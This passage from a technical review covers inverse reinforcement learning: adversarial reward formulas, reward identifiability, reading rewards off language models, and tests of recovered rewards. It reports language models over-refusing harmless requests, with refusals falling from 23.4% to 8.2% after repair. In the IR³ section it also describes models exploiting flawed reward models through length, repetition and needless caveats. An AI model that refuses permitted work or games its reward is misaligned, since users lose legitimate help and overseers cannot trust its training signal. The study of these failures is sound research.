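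With the absorbing state, the sum did best on every task where a trained agent supplied the demonstrations, and $-\log(1-D)$ did best where a human did. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the learner may have been unable to match the human demonstrations exactly, because the humans stopped when they judged the task complete, while the learner had to act for exactly 200 steps. The sum corresponds to a divergence that is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does, as the $-\infty$ entries in the table illustrate, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite. This explanation is plausible, though only two of the tasks had human demonstrations.

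A fourth formula, which sets the reward to $-\ell e^{\ell}$ with $\ell = \log(d^E/d^\pi)$, did much worse than the others. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because the exponential makes some rewards enormous. The formula can also reward the learner for moving away from the expert's behavior. Suppose the expert picks each of two options half the time and the learner picks the first 80% of the time. The formula gives 0.29 for the first option and −2.29 for the second, so a learner trained on these rewards will pick the first even more often.

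Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the learner's observations, a seemingly minor choice, often had a larger effect than changing the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt. They scored agents by the true reward of the environment in which the agents trained, so their study is about imitation and doesn't test whether any formula recovers the expert's reward.

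More recently, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model search for a better formula. The model combined and altered existing formulas, written as code, and the search kept those whose trained policies came closest to the expert's behaviour in a small version of the game Space Invaders. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best one was

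$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,\big(\tanh(\ell) + 1\big) = \frac{D^3}{D^2 + (1-D)^2}$$

It beat the older formulas on two other small games and, by most measures, on simulated robots. It did better than $-\log(1-D)$ with three of five methods of regularising the classifier. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. They attribute its success to rewards that stay between 0 and 1 and are close to zero for behaviour that looks random.

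In the looping example, the new formula gives 0.25 per step at $D = 0.5$, so finishing in 10 steps gives a return of 2.4, and an endless loop has a higher return only if its $D$ is above about 0.25. The survival bias remains but is much weaker than under $-\log(1-D)$, where the threshold was 0.064. On the games, where episodes varied in length, $\log D$ and the sum did badly. According to Chirra and colleagues, this was probably because negative rewards encouraged agents to end the game early. The problem that Kostrikov and colleagues described in 2018 still affects comparisons between formulas.

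### Putting the reward inside the classifier

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would survive training. Their method, adversarial IRL, gives the classifier the learner's own action probabilities and a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The network learns only $f$. Substituting this $D$ into the sum formula gives

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

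A learner that maximises this over time is maximising $f$ plus an entropy bonus, so it solves the planning problem of maximum causal entropy IRL with $f$ as the reward. At the ideal end point, $D$ is still one half everywhere, but now this means that $\exp f$ equals the expert's action probability. The information that disappears from $D$ therefore remains in $f$:

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$$

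This is the log-policy reward again, which only restates the expert's behaviour. Fu and colleagues call it a heavily "entangled" reward.

They therefore split $f$ into a reward $g$ that depends only on the state and a shaping term built from a second network $h$:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

In the two-state world, the true rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B. For the soft-optimal expert, a state-only $g$ again requires $h(B) - h(A) = 1$. If we set $h(A) = 0$, the log-policy rewards of −0.34 and −1.24 give $g(A) = -1.24$ and $g(B) = -0.24$. These differ by 1, as the true rewards do, so $g$ is the true reward minus a constant, and $h$ accounts for the difference in future value.

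Fu and colleagues prove that this works generally if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are linked as the graph test described earlier requires. The proof starts from the end point, where $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ must equal $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ for every possible step. Here $V$ is the expert's soft value. Rearranging shows that $V - h$ must be the same for all states that can follow $s$. The links extend this to every state, so $h$ equals $V$ and $g$ equals $r$, each up to a constant.

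The reward can be identified here because it is assumed to depend only on the state. Under that assumption, the learner could identify it just as well by estimating the expert's policy from action counts and then solving the equations. The adversarial game adds a way to find $g$ in large environments with unknown transitions.

In a companion theorem, Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, then any reward that gives the right behaviour under all transitions must also depend only on the state. The theorem does not show that only such rewards can transfer in general. If an expert cares about its actions, its own reward depends on them and still gives the right behaviour under all transitions.

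### When the assumptions fail

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can hurt even imitation. On a simulated running robot, the expert scored 1,811 and Fu and colleagues' unrestricted version scored 1,839, but their state-only version scored 892, presumably because the task's reward depends on more than the current state.

If $g$ may depend on actions, the split of $f$ into $g$ and the other term is no longer unique. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding any shaping to $g$ and subtracting it from the other term leaves $f$ unchanged, so training does not favor the true reward. In small random worlds, Fu and colleagues found that the action-dependent version returned a shaped reward, while the state-only version recovered the true one.

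Random transitions cause a different problem. The same action can lead to a good or a bad next state, so $h(s')$ changes $f$ even though the expert's action probability stays the same. The classifier therefore generally can't reach its ideal form. Fu and colleagues treat $f$ as a single-sample estimate of the right quantity, and Rawat and Rust describe the split as approximate.

Even a perfectly trained classifier might not yield a reward that transfers. Fu and colleagues state their transfer result for any transitions that link all the states, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose there are three states, P, Q and R. From any of them, one action leads to P or R with equal probability and the other leads to Q, so all the states are linked. An expert who values the states equally picks each action half the time. So does an expert who gets 1 in P, 0 in Q and −1 in R, because both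 actions are worth the same on average. If the second expert could later choose P directly, they would usually do so. According to the lecture note, random transitions require an additional condition, which adversarial IRL cannot enforce. Fu and colleagues' random worlds presumably met it, since the state-only version succeeded there.

These theorems also describe the end point of an adversarial game, which training may not reach. Chen and colleagues argue that adversarial training is unstable and sensitive to its settings, which makes it hard to recover rewards reliably. Orsini and colleagues found that giving the classifier the learner's probabilities significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with an algorithm that reuses old data, and that the shaping term made little difference. They note that Fu and colleagues introduced both features to get a transferable reward,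 but the Orsini study didn't measure transfer.

### Using the exit as an anchor

One way to drop the state-only assumption is to use what economists call an anchor action, whose reward is assumed to be known. *Deep PQR* (2020) uses adversarial imitation only to estimate the expert's policy, then works out the reward using an anchor action such as doing nothing. This works even when transitions are random.

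Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 application by Lee and colleagues to fiction that people read in instalments. At each chapter, a reader can continue or quit. Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting to zero and the value of having quit to zero as well. With those two numbers fixed, the equation for quitting becomes

$$\log \pi(\text{quit} \mid s) = 0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - h(s)$$

So $h(s)$ is $-\log \pi(\text{quit} \mid s)$, and the chapters that few readers abandon have the highest values. Suppose 10% of readers quit at one chapter and 20% at the next, with a discount of 0.9. Then $h$ is 2.30 at the first chapter and 1.61 at the second, and the reward for reading on at the first is

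$$\log 0.9 - 0.9 \times 1.61 + 2.30 \approx 0.75$$

Lee and colleagues use neural networks to let the reward depend on a chapter's text. They then use this reward to predict how readers would respond to other pricing schemes, such as free access for those willing to wait.

An exit option is a more natural anchor than most because a reader who quits stops paying and reading. But the value of quitting may still vary. If the second chapter ends at a satisfying point, so that quitting there is worth 1 instead of 0, the same behaviour implies a reward of about −0.15 for reading on at the first chapter.

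### The classifier as a choice of features

Econometrics also offers a better reason to use a classifier. Economists often fit a model by simulating data from it and adjusting its parameters until certain moments, such as Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, match those in the real data. They have to choose which moments to match and how to weight them, and a poor choice wastes data.

According to Rawat and Rust, Kaji and colleagues proved in 2023 that training a model against a logistic classifier becomes equivalent, as the sample grows, to matching moments with the best possible weights. If the model is correct, its parameter estimates are then as precise as the data allow.

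The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives some intuition for this. When the learner is close to the expert, the divergence, as Ho and Ermon define it, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(d^\pi(s,a) - d^E(s,a)\big)^2}{d^E(s,a)}$$

with both occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. This is a sum of squared differences in visit frequencies, each divided by the expert's own frequency. For independent samples, the sampling variance of a small frequency is roughly proportional to the frequency itself, so the formula gives less weight to differences that are likely to be noise.

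Rawat and Rust conclude that the discriminator is "an optimal moment selector" and "not merely a learned cost function", and that this justifies adversarial IRL in large problems. This is a good argument for using the discriminator to fit a model to behaviour. It extends to the reward if the model's parameters are reward weights that can be identified from behaviour, since the precision then applies to those weights. If the model is a policy network with no such structure, as in Ho and Ermon's method, the result concerns only how well the learner estimates the expert's policy.

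## Reading a reward off a language model trained on demonstrations

Several recent papers argue that a reward can be extracted from a language model without further training, even though a language model is a policy network and has no separate reward inside it. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people or other models have written. When the texts are good responses to prompts, researchers call this training supervised fine-tuning. It is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, and the papers claim that it is also IRL.

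### Writing as a series of choices

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes writing as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum of $H$ tokens. Later tokens count as much as earlier ones, so $\gamma = 1$. The paper notes that only the reward is missing.

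The state is the text so far, which records every earlier choice, so there is only one route to each state. Assuming a state-only reward therefore doesn't help resolve the ambiguity, because such a reward can already depend on every past action. However, actions can't swap effects as the two actions did in the two-state world, because appending a token always does the same thing. The main thing that changes between training and use is the prompt.

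Potential shaping is also less harmful here, since it only moves reward between the tokens of a response. If the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature, its policy determines the total reward $R$ of every complete response up to a constant for each prompt:

$$R(\text{response}) = \alpha \log \pi_E(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

That is enough to rank all responses to the same prompt. The weak point is the behaviour model, under which people write each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its quality. If 60% of writers think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% say Canberra, the formula gives Sydney a reward $0.41\alpha$ higher than Canberra's.

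### Logits as Q-values

For each possible next token, a language model computes a score called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The same formula turns soft Q-values into a soft-optimal policy. If we treat the logits as Q-values and let $V$ be their smoothed maximum, as before, we can run the soft Bellman equation backwards to get a reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

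Garg and colleagues used this inverse step in IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that searches for a Q-function directly instead of alternating between a reward and a policy. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and no penalty on the reward, it maximises

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

This is the maximum causal entropy objective again, written in terms of $Q$. It is the expert's total reward minus the soft value of the starting state.

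Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that for text this objective is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning. The proof adds and subtracts $V(s_t)$ at each step. Since $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ is the log-probability of the token, and the remaining values cancel along the response, only the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is left:

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

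Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion by a similar argument in *Generalist Reward Models*. They call the result the "endogenous reward" and stress that it is "not a heuristic".

The theorem holds for bad models as well as good ones, because the log-policy reward and its shaped versions fit any policy that gives every token some probability. Suppose we train a model on arithmetic in which every answer is one too high. Its logits are valid soft Q-values, and its reward is higher for "2 + 2 = 5" than for "2 + 2 = 4". So the theorem can't establish that a reward is useful. That depends on the training text, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions behind the endogenous reward. This assumption is plausible for carefully chosen responses but hard to believe for the web pages used in pre-training.

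Shaping also makes the reward for a single token partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit in a state moves 5 units of reward from the previous token to the next one without changing the next-token training loss.

Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot recover the true reward, even from perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. They prove instead that the endogenous reward predicts preferences between pairs of responses. If the expert is soft-optimal and the model's log-probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the predicted preference probabilities are off by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$. For a response of $H = 100$ tokens with $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

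They also treat some existing automated judges as special cases. One judge takes an answer, followed by the question of whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The formula would fit equally well if the model gave "Yes" a high probability for every answer, so the fit does not show that the judge is good, though it may well be.

Li, Xu and colleagues found in experiments that the endogenous reward outperformed language models prompted to act as judges and could beat reward models trained on human preferences. These results are better evidence than the theorem because they concern what particular models learned from particular texts.

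They also claim that reinforcement learning with this reward reduces the growth of the error bound from $H^2$ to $H$. But $H^2$ is only an upper bound, and Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss does better when the expert is deterministic. If training keeps the entropy bonus at the same temperature, the best policy for the endogenous reward is the original model, so any improvement has to come from weakening the bonus. This shifts the model towards its most probable responses, which helps if its less probable responses are mostly mistakes.

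Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on the identity in *LC-ERD*, assuming that logits are soft Q-values, but they say that the resulting reward measures how likely a piece of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. They correct for this by adding the change in a potential that measures agreement with the model's own verified solutions. If the potential were fixed, this would be ordinary shaping, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Their potential shifts with the policy during training, however, and they add a separate loss that pulls the model towards the verified solutions. That loss, which relies on a check of the final answers, seems a more likely source of any lasting improvement than the correction.

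### Why raw log-probability favours short answers

Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers a response's total score or leaves it unchanged. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token response scores −6.9 and a 20-token response scores −13.9. A model trained to maximise this score learns to stop early, for much the same reason that the $\log D$ reward encouraged agents to end an episode.

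The theory doesn't have this length bias because it includes an entropy bonus. If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each step, each choice lowers the log-probability by 0.69 and adds an entropy bonus of 0.69, so length doesn't affect the total. The bias appears when researchers use the theory's reward without the bonus.

The same omission favours bland text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) points out that log-probability rewards the most predictable continuation in any context. To correct this, it compares a specialist model, fine-tuned on good writing in one field, with a generalist model, so that text gets less reward for being predictable to both.

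Li, Vu and colleagues make a similar comparison between two stages of the same training run. They save a copy of the model halfway through supervised fine-tuning and use the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the finished model. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of training made it more probable. They then train the finished model further with this reward, using new responses to the same prompts.

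They say the baseline cancels the length bias, but it may reverse it. If the halfway model gives each token a probability of 0.4 and the finished model gives it 0.5, a 10-token response scores 2.2 and a 20-token response scores 4.5. On text that the finished model writes itself, the average reward per token can't be negative, because it equals the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how much their predictions differ. Longer responses therefore tend to score higher, though perhaps only slightly.

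### What the baseline achieves

Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100,000 prompts with demonstrations and then applied their method. GPT-4o compared the new responses with those of the fine-tuned model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the new responses won on Arena-Hard, one of their benchmarks, counting each tie as half a win. A score of 50 means no improvement over fine-tuning alone.

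| Reward | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to the halfway model, token by token | 62.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| Same reward, paid in full at the end | 60.3 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 58.0 |
| Inverse soft Bellman reward, including the values | 59.3 | 52.9 | 51.8 | 56.0 |
| Log-probability without a baseline | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 48.1 |

On two other sets of prompts, the full method won 57% to 67% of comparisons. Scores on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The method did best with a discount of 1 and a baseline from about the middle of training. An earlier baseline made the rewards large and noisy, and a later one left too little difference between the models.

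Using log-probability alone as the reward made all four models worse on Arena-Hard, although this is the reward the equivalence theorem supports. The reward that worked best subtracts the halfway model's log-probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover it, because this subtraction is not potential shaping and can change which response is best.

Two further results in the paper don't close this gap. The first bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, given a strongly convex penalty on rewards. But the proof assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the end point, so the reward there is whatever minimises the penalty. With a squared penalty, that reward is zero for every token, whoever the expert is. The second guarantees that the true reward improves once the learned reward has risen by more than $2H$ times its largest error per token. At the experiments' limit of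 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 would require a rise of more than 20.

A different behaviour model gives a better account of the baseline. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe an expert who starts from a default policy $\pi_0$ and pays a cost for departing from it. If the cost is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the default, the expert's choices are

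$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

Rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each state. Li, Vu and colleagues' reward has this form, with the halfway model as the default $\pi_0$. It is odd to describe the person or model that wrote the demonstrations as having this default, but the description helps to explain what the training does.

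For example, suppose the halfway model picks one of two answers 40% of the time and the finished model picks it 50% of the time. If further training starts from the finished model with a penalty weight of 1 on departures from it, the best policy continues the trend and picks that answer 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the figure is 98%. Li, Vu and colleagues used 0.00001, so presumably limited training stopped the models from going much further.

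Continuing the trend makes sense if the model was still learning something useful in the second half of fine-tuning, and it probably was, judging by the win rates. In one example, the researchers changed a correct calculation of overtime pay from 5 × 1.2 × 10 to 5 × 2.2 × 10. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and barely changed elsewhere. So the reward can locate an error, though one example isn't enough to tell how often it does.

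### Inferring what a model was rewarded for

In one important case, the formula with a default policy describes how the expert was actually produced. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it while staying close to its starting point. If training fully succeeds with the usual KL penalty, the finished model is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

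*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to infer the reward from sampled responses, without access to the models' probabilities. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and four from the starting model. A separate network scores all five and learns to pick out the trained model's response. With enough data, the best score for a response is the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for each prompt. This equals the reward divided by $\beta$, up to another constant for each prompt.

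They tested it on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models, so they could compare the inferred reward with the real one, which is rarely possible in IRL. The rank correlation between the two rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim at least 0.89 in every case in their introduction. The two rewards ranked 84% to 88% of response pairs the same way. They then trained the starting model again with the inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred this model's responses to the original trained model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to an even split.

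This is good evidence of recovery, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew the form of the expert's objective, had the model from before training, and could sample as many responses as they wanted. They also treated each response as a single action, so there was no shaping ambiguity between tokens. Even with these advantages, none of which a human expert offers, the inferred reward misorders about one pair in seven.

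Beigi and colleagues use the inferred reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model. They break the inferred reward into a sum of simpler features and flag those that contribute an unusually large amount in known examples of hacking. They set the threshold by hand at two standard deviations above normal, and the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples from someone who already knows what the hacking looks like. On responses biased towards length, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as repetition and unnecessary caveats.

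Training against the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmful ones. So the inferred reward was accurate enough to guide a repair. The method would be less helpful against a kind of hacking that nobody had noticed.

### A reward with eight features

A language model's log-probability is hard to interpret as a reward, and it may depend too much on exact wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives how training on one response changes the log-probability reward of another. The formula includes a factor for each pair of tokens that depends on whether the two are the same, so a good answer in different words may benefit less from that training.

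Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe each response by eight numbers. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five measure how much the response concerns each of five automatically chosen topics, and the last is its length. Their method, PARED, trains a logistic discriminator on these features, their squares and their products, which gives 44 weights. The reward is $\log D$, assigned once to the whole response.

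GPT-5.1 wrote the paper's 4,000 main demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had a separate reward. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and another language model compared its responses after training with those of the original model. After supervised fine-tuning, the learner won 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Adding PARED raised this to 85.8%. Adding DPO instead, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, raised it to 82.0%. The confidence intervals for PARED and DPO overlap.

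It is less clear how much of this comes from the demonstrations, because two of the features already rate quality. Without fine-tuning, training on the plain average of the two ratings did about as well as PARED (72.4% against 72.1%). After fine-tuning, the plain average lowered the score to 73.8%, so the learned weights helped in that case. With a Gemma model, however, the plain average reached 75.9% after fine-tuning, while PARED reached only 61.8%.

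Wiliński and colleagues fitted the reward once, kept it fixed and trained the fine-tuned model on it. The reward had large positive weights on length, and the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator nearly always rated the learner's responses as more expert-like than the expert's, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the discriminator throughout training kept responses near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate.

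The small set of weights made the fault easy to find, which is an advantage over log-probabilities. But only the version that was repeatedly refitted worked. Wiliński and colleagues show that the best discriminator has zero weights when the learner matches the expert's averages for the features, their squares and their products. After refitting, their discriminator could barely distinguish the learner from the expert. As with other adversarial rewards, its final weights are therefore a poor guide to what the expert valued. The fixed weights could have been inspected and reused, but training on them taught the learner the wrong behaviour. Leaving length out of the features largely solved the problem, with win rates of 83.7% for the fixed reward and 84.6% for the refitted one.

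### Rewards for steps of reasoning

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution in mathematics or programming separately. Checking only the final answer would give every step the same feedback. The model is a neural network that learns by maximum entropy IRL from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to 7,000 problems in each subject, with four solutions per problem.

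The likelihood of the expert's solutions depends on a sum over every possible solution, which is impossible to compute. The learner estimates it from its own samples and gives each sample $\tau$ the weight

$$w = \frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{\pi(\tau)}$$

This corrects for sampling from the current policy instead of the soft-optimal one. Wu, Zhu and colleagues show that the resulting objective is equivalent to training a discriminator of the form Fu and colleagues used, applied to whole solutions.

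The working algorithm makes several further choices. It averages the rewards over a solution instead of summing them, to discourage reward hacking. In the main experiments, it also rewards the learner for correct final answers and gives the step rewards only 5% or 10% of the weight given to correctness. It counts the learner's correct solutions as expert data and only its failures as learner data, and training was unstable without this change.

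Ordinary IRL trains the reward to distinguish the expert from the learner, but counting correct solutions as expert data trains it partly to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This version therefore needs a way to check answers, although the paper presents its framework as needing the fewest assumptions of any such method.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the method solved an average of 33.5% of problems across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.7% for the same reinforcement learning algorithm with correctness rewards alone. The paper's text gives the improvement as 2.8 points, but its table shows 1.8. Two additional problems solved on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, account for 1.3 of the 1.8 points. The gains were larger in programming (27.7% against 24.1%) and with Qwen3-4B-Base (41.6% against 38.4% in mathematics). When the models sampled their answers instead of always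 choosing the most probable token, the gains in mathematics shrank to 0.7 and 1.2 points.

When Wu and colleagues stopped counting the learner's correct answers as expert data, the smaller model's mathematics average fell to 31.7%, the same score as without step rewards. For that model at least, the improvement depended on the answer check, not on the expert's solutions alone.

Wu and colleagues froze the step reward and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on another set of mathematics problems. They gave no reward for correct answers, but penalized answers in the wrong format to limit reward hacking. The result was comparable to training with correctness rewards. This is some evidence that the step reward transfers to new problems, though within the same subject and with the same base model.

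### When judging is simpler than writing

It is puzzling that learning a reward should help in any of these methods, because a reward learned from demonstrations or comparisons can't contain more information about the expert than the data did, and samples from the learner add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this puzzle, mainly for preferences, where one can either fit the policy directly or learn a reward first and then train the policy on it.

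They prove that the two routes can be equivalent. Suppose the available rewards are exactly the sums of log-probabilities under the available policies. If both routes find their best solutions, training with an entropy bonus on the best-fitting reward gives the same policy as direct fitting. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result for demonstrations is similar. A second theorem covers a variant of SPIN, which trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own responses. On average, the variant's update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning.

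The usual argument that a learner needs practice to recover from its mistakes is weaker for language models, which normally can't delete a token. Swamy and colleagues also give evidence against several other explanations, including that training on a reward keeps the model closer to its starting point and that the reward model can learn from a wider range of data.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is often simpler than generating. The rules for checking a completed sudoku fit in a sentence, but a policy that fills in the grid has to solve the puzzle. A learner with limited data might find the simple rule and then use computation to find a policy that satisfies it. In effect, learning the reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal under some simple reward. In controlled experiments on summarising text, they found more support for this explanation than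 for the alternatives they considered.

If they are right, simplicity should give a log-probability reward no advantage, because the reward is exactly as complicated as the policy it came from. The improvements in *Beyond Imitation* would then need another explanation, plausibly that they come from continuing the trend of fine-tuning. PARED fits the argument better, since its 44 weights are far simpler than a language model.

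The results of rePIRL are harder to interpret. Its reward model was usually as large as the policy, and replacing it with a smaller one reduced the mathematics averages by 1.7 and 2.9 points. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' argument that a simple rule can be easier to learn even when the reward and the policy use the same kind of network. But it means we can't measure a reward's simplicity by counting parameters, which makes their explanation harder to test.

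The argument also assumes that the simple judge is good. PARED's fixed reward for length was very simple, and reinforcement learning easily found a policy that satisfied it.

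## How a recovered reward can be tested

Beigi and colleagues compared their inferred rewards with the ones used to train the models, and Wu and colleagues froze a step reward and trained a new model on it. Researchers can also test a recovered reward by using it to predict held-out behaviour or to plan in a changed environment. A reward can pass one of these four tests and fail the others, so it matters which ones a paper reports.

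### Predicting held-out behaviour

The cheapest test is to set aside some recordings of the expert, infer a reward from the rest and see how well it predicts the actions in the unused recordings. A common score is the log-probability of those actions:

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} \log \pi_r(a\mid s)$$

The reward $r$ affects this score only through $\pi_r$, the policy that the behaviour model derives from it. For a noisy expert, all rewards in the feasible set give the same policy, so they get the same score however many recordings the researcher sets aside. In the two-state world, the true reward, the shaped reward and the log-policy reward all give the action towards B a probability of 71% and have an average loss of 0.60 per action. A reward that instead gives the action towards A a probability of 71% has a loss of 0.98. Held-out prediction can therefore reveal a reward that doesn't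 fit, or a method that has memorised its recordings, but it can't distinguish between rewards that fit.

The test is even weaker for an expert who never errs, since the zero reward then fits any recording.

### Training a fresh agent

A stricter test is to freeze the reward and train a new agent on it from scratch in the original environment. The zero reward fails because it doesn't favor any behavior over another. Adversarial rewards that only corrected one learner's faults also fail.

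Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, ran this test on adversarial IRL in a simulated maze, where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.19. The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did about as well, scoring −5.43 with a state-only reward and −5.05 with one that could depend on actions. But new agents trained on the frozen rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze.

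An agent's failure doesn't prove the reward is wrong, because the training algorithm may be at fault. That seems unlikely here, because the same procedure scored −5.47 with a reward fitted to labelled examples and −5.57 with one learned from preferences between trajectories. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards were reasonable for the transitions their own policies made but not for the different ones a new agent makes.

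When the expert is noisy, a good planner does equally well in the original environment with any feasible reward. Passing a test there therefore doesn't show which of these rewards is correct, and telling them apart requires changing the environment.

### Moving the wall and disabling the legs

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, then trained a new policy on it in another. In one task, an agent in a maze had to go around the left side of a wall during training and the right side in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards. For the test, they shrank and disabled its two front legs.

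In the maze, only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently got the agent to the goal. When the reward could also depend on actions, the agent followed its old path, which the wall now blocked. A policy copied directly from Ho and Ermon's method scored −29.9. An older adversarial method, which evaluates whole trajectories, scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

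The disabled ant trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3 on average, and it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The copied policy scored −58.8, and the trajectory method scored −44.8 and −43.4. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was useful, but the resulting behaviour fell well short of the "optimal or near-optimal" behaviour that the paper describes.

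The most informative comparison is between the two versions of adversarial IRL, because they differ only in the class of rewards. The trajectory method had already done badly in the original tasks, so its failure after the change is little evidence about transfer. Fu and colleagues also changed the transitions in their small random worlds. There the state-only reward still gave optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward gave behaviour only slightly better than random.

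Later attempts disagree. Gleave and colleagues used the same maze, and after they moved the wall, agents trained on the adversarial rewards scored −22.7 and −29.0, against −6.59 for the true reward. These rewards had already failed in the original maze, so training had not produced a usable reward even before the wall moved. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports success on both of Fu's tasks with a different pair of training algorithms, PPO while learning the reward and SAC for the new agent. To check that this was not luck, the researchers trained new agents on six saved versions of each reward, and all did well. The ant's reward took 9 million steps to learn and was still changing after 4 million. The result therefore seems to depend on the training algorithm and on when one freezes the reward, which the identification theorems don't cover.

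### Measuring the distance to the true reward

A researcher who knows the true reward can compare the recovered reward with it directly, without training an agent. But subtracting one from the other is misleading. Subtraction gives a large difference between a reward and 100 times that reward, even though both rank all policies the same way. It also gives a small difference between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank policies in opposite orders.

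Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, ignores scaling and shaping. One computes it as follows:

1. Choose a distribution over states and one over actions, for instance uniform ones. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for a transition from $s$ with a random action and a random next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states.
2. Replace each reward with its canonical form, $C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma m(s') - m(s) - \gamma \bar m$. Any potential added to $r$ also changes the averages, and the changes cancel.
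3. Choose a "coverage" distribution over transitions and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms.
4. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1.

In the two-state world, the canonical form of the true reward is 0.45 for every transition into B and −0.45 for every transition into A. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward to two rewards that failed when the actions swapped effects. Both of these rewards depend only on the state and the action.

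| Reward | Coverage: original transitions | Original and swapped | Swapped only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Log-policy reward | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

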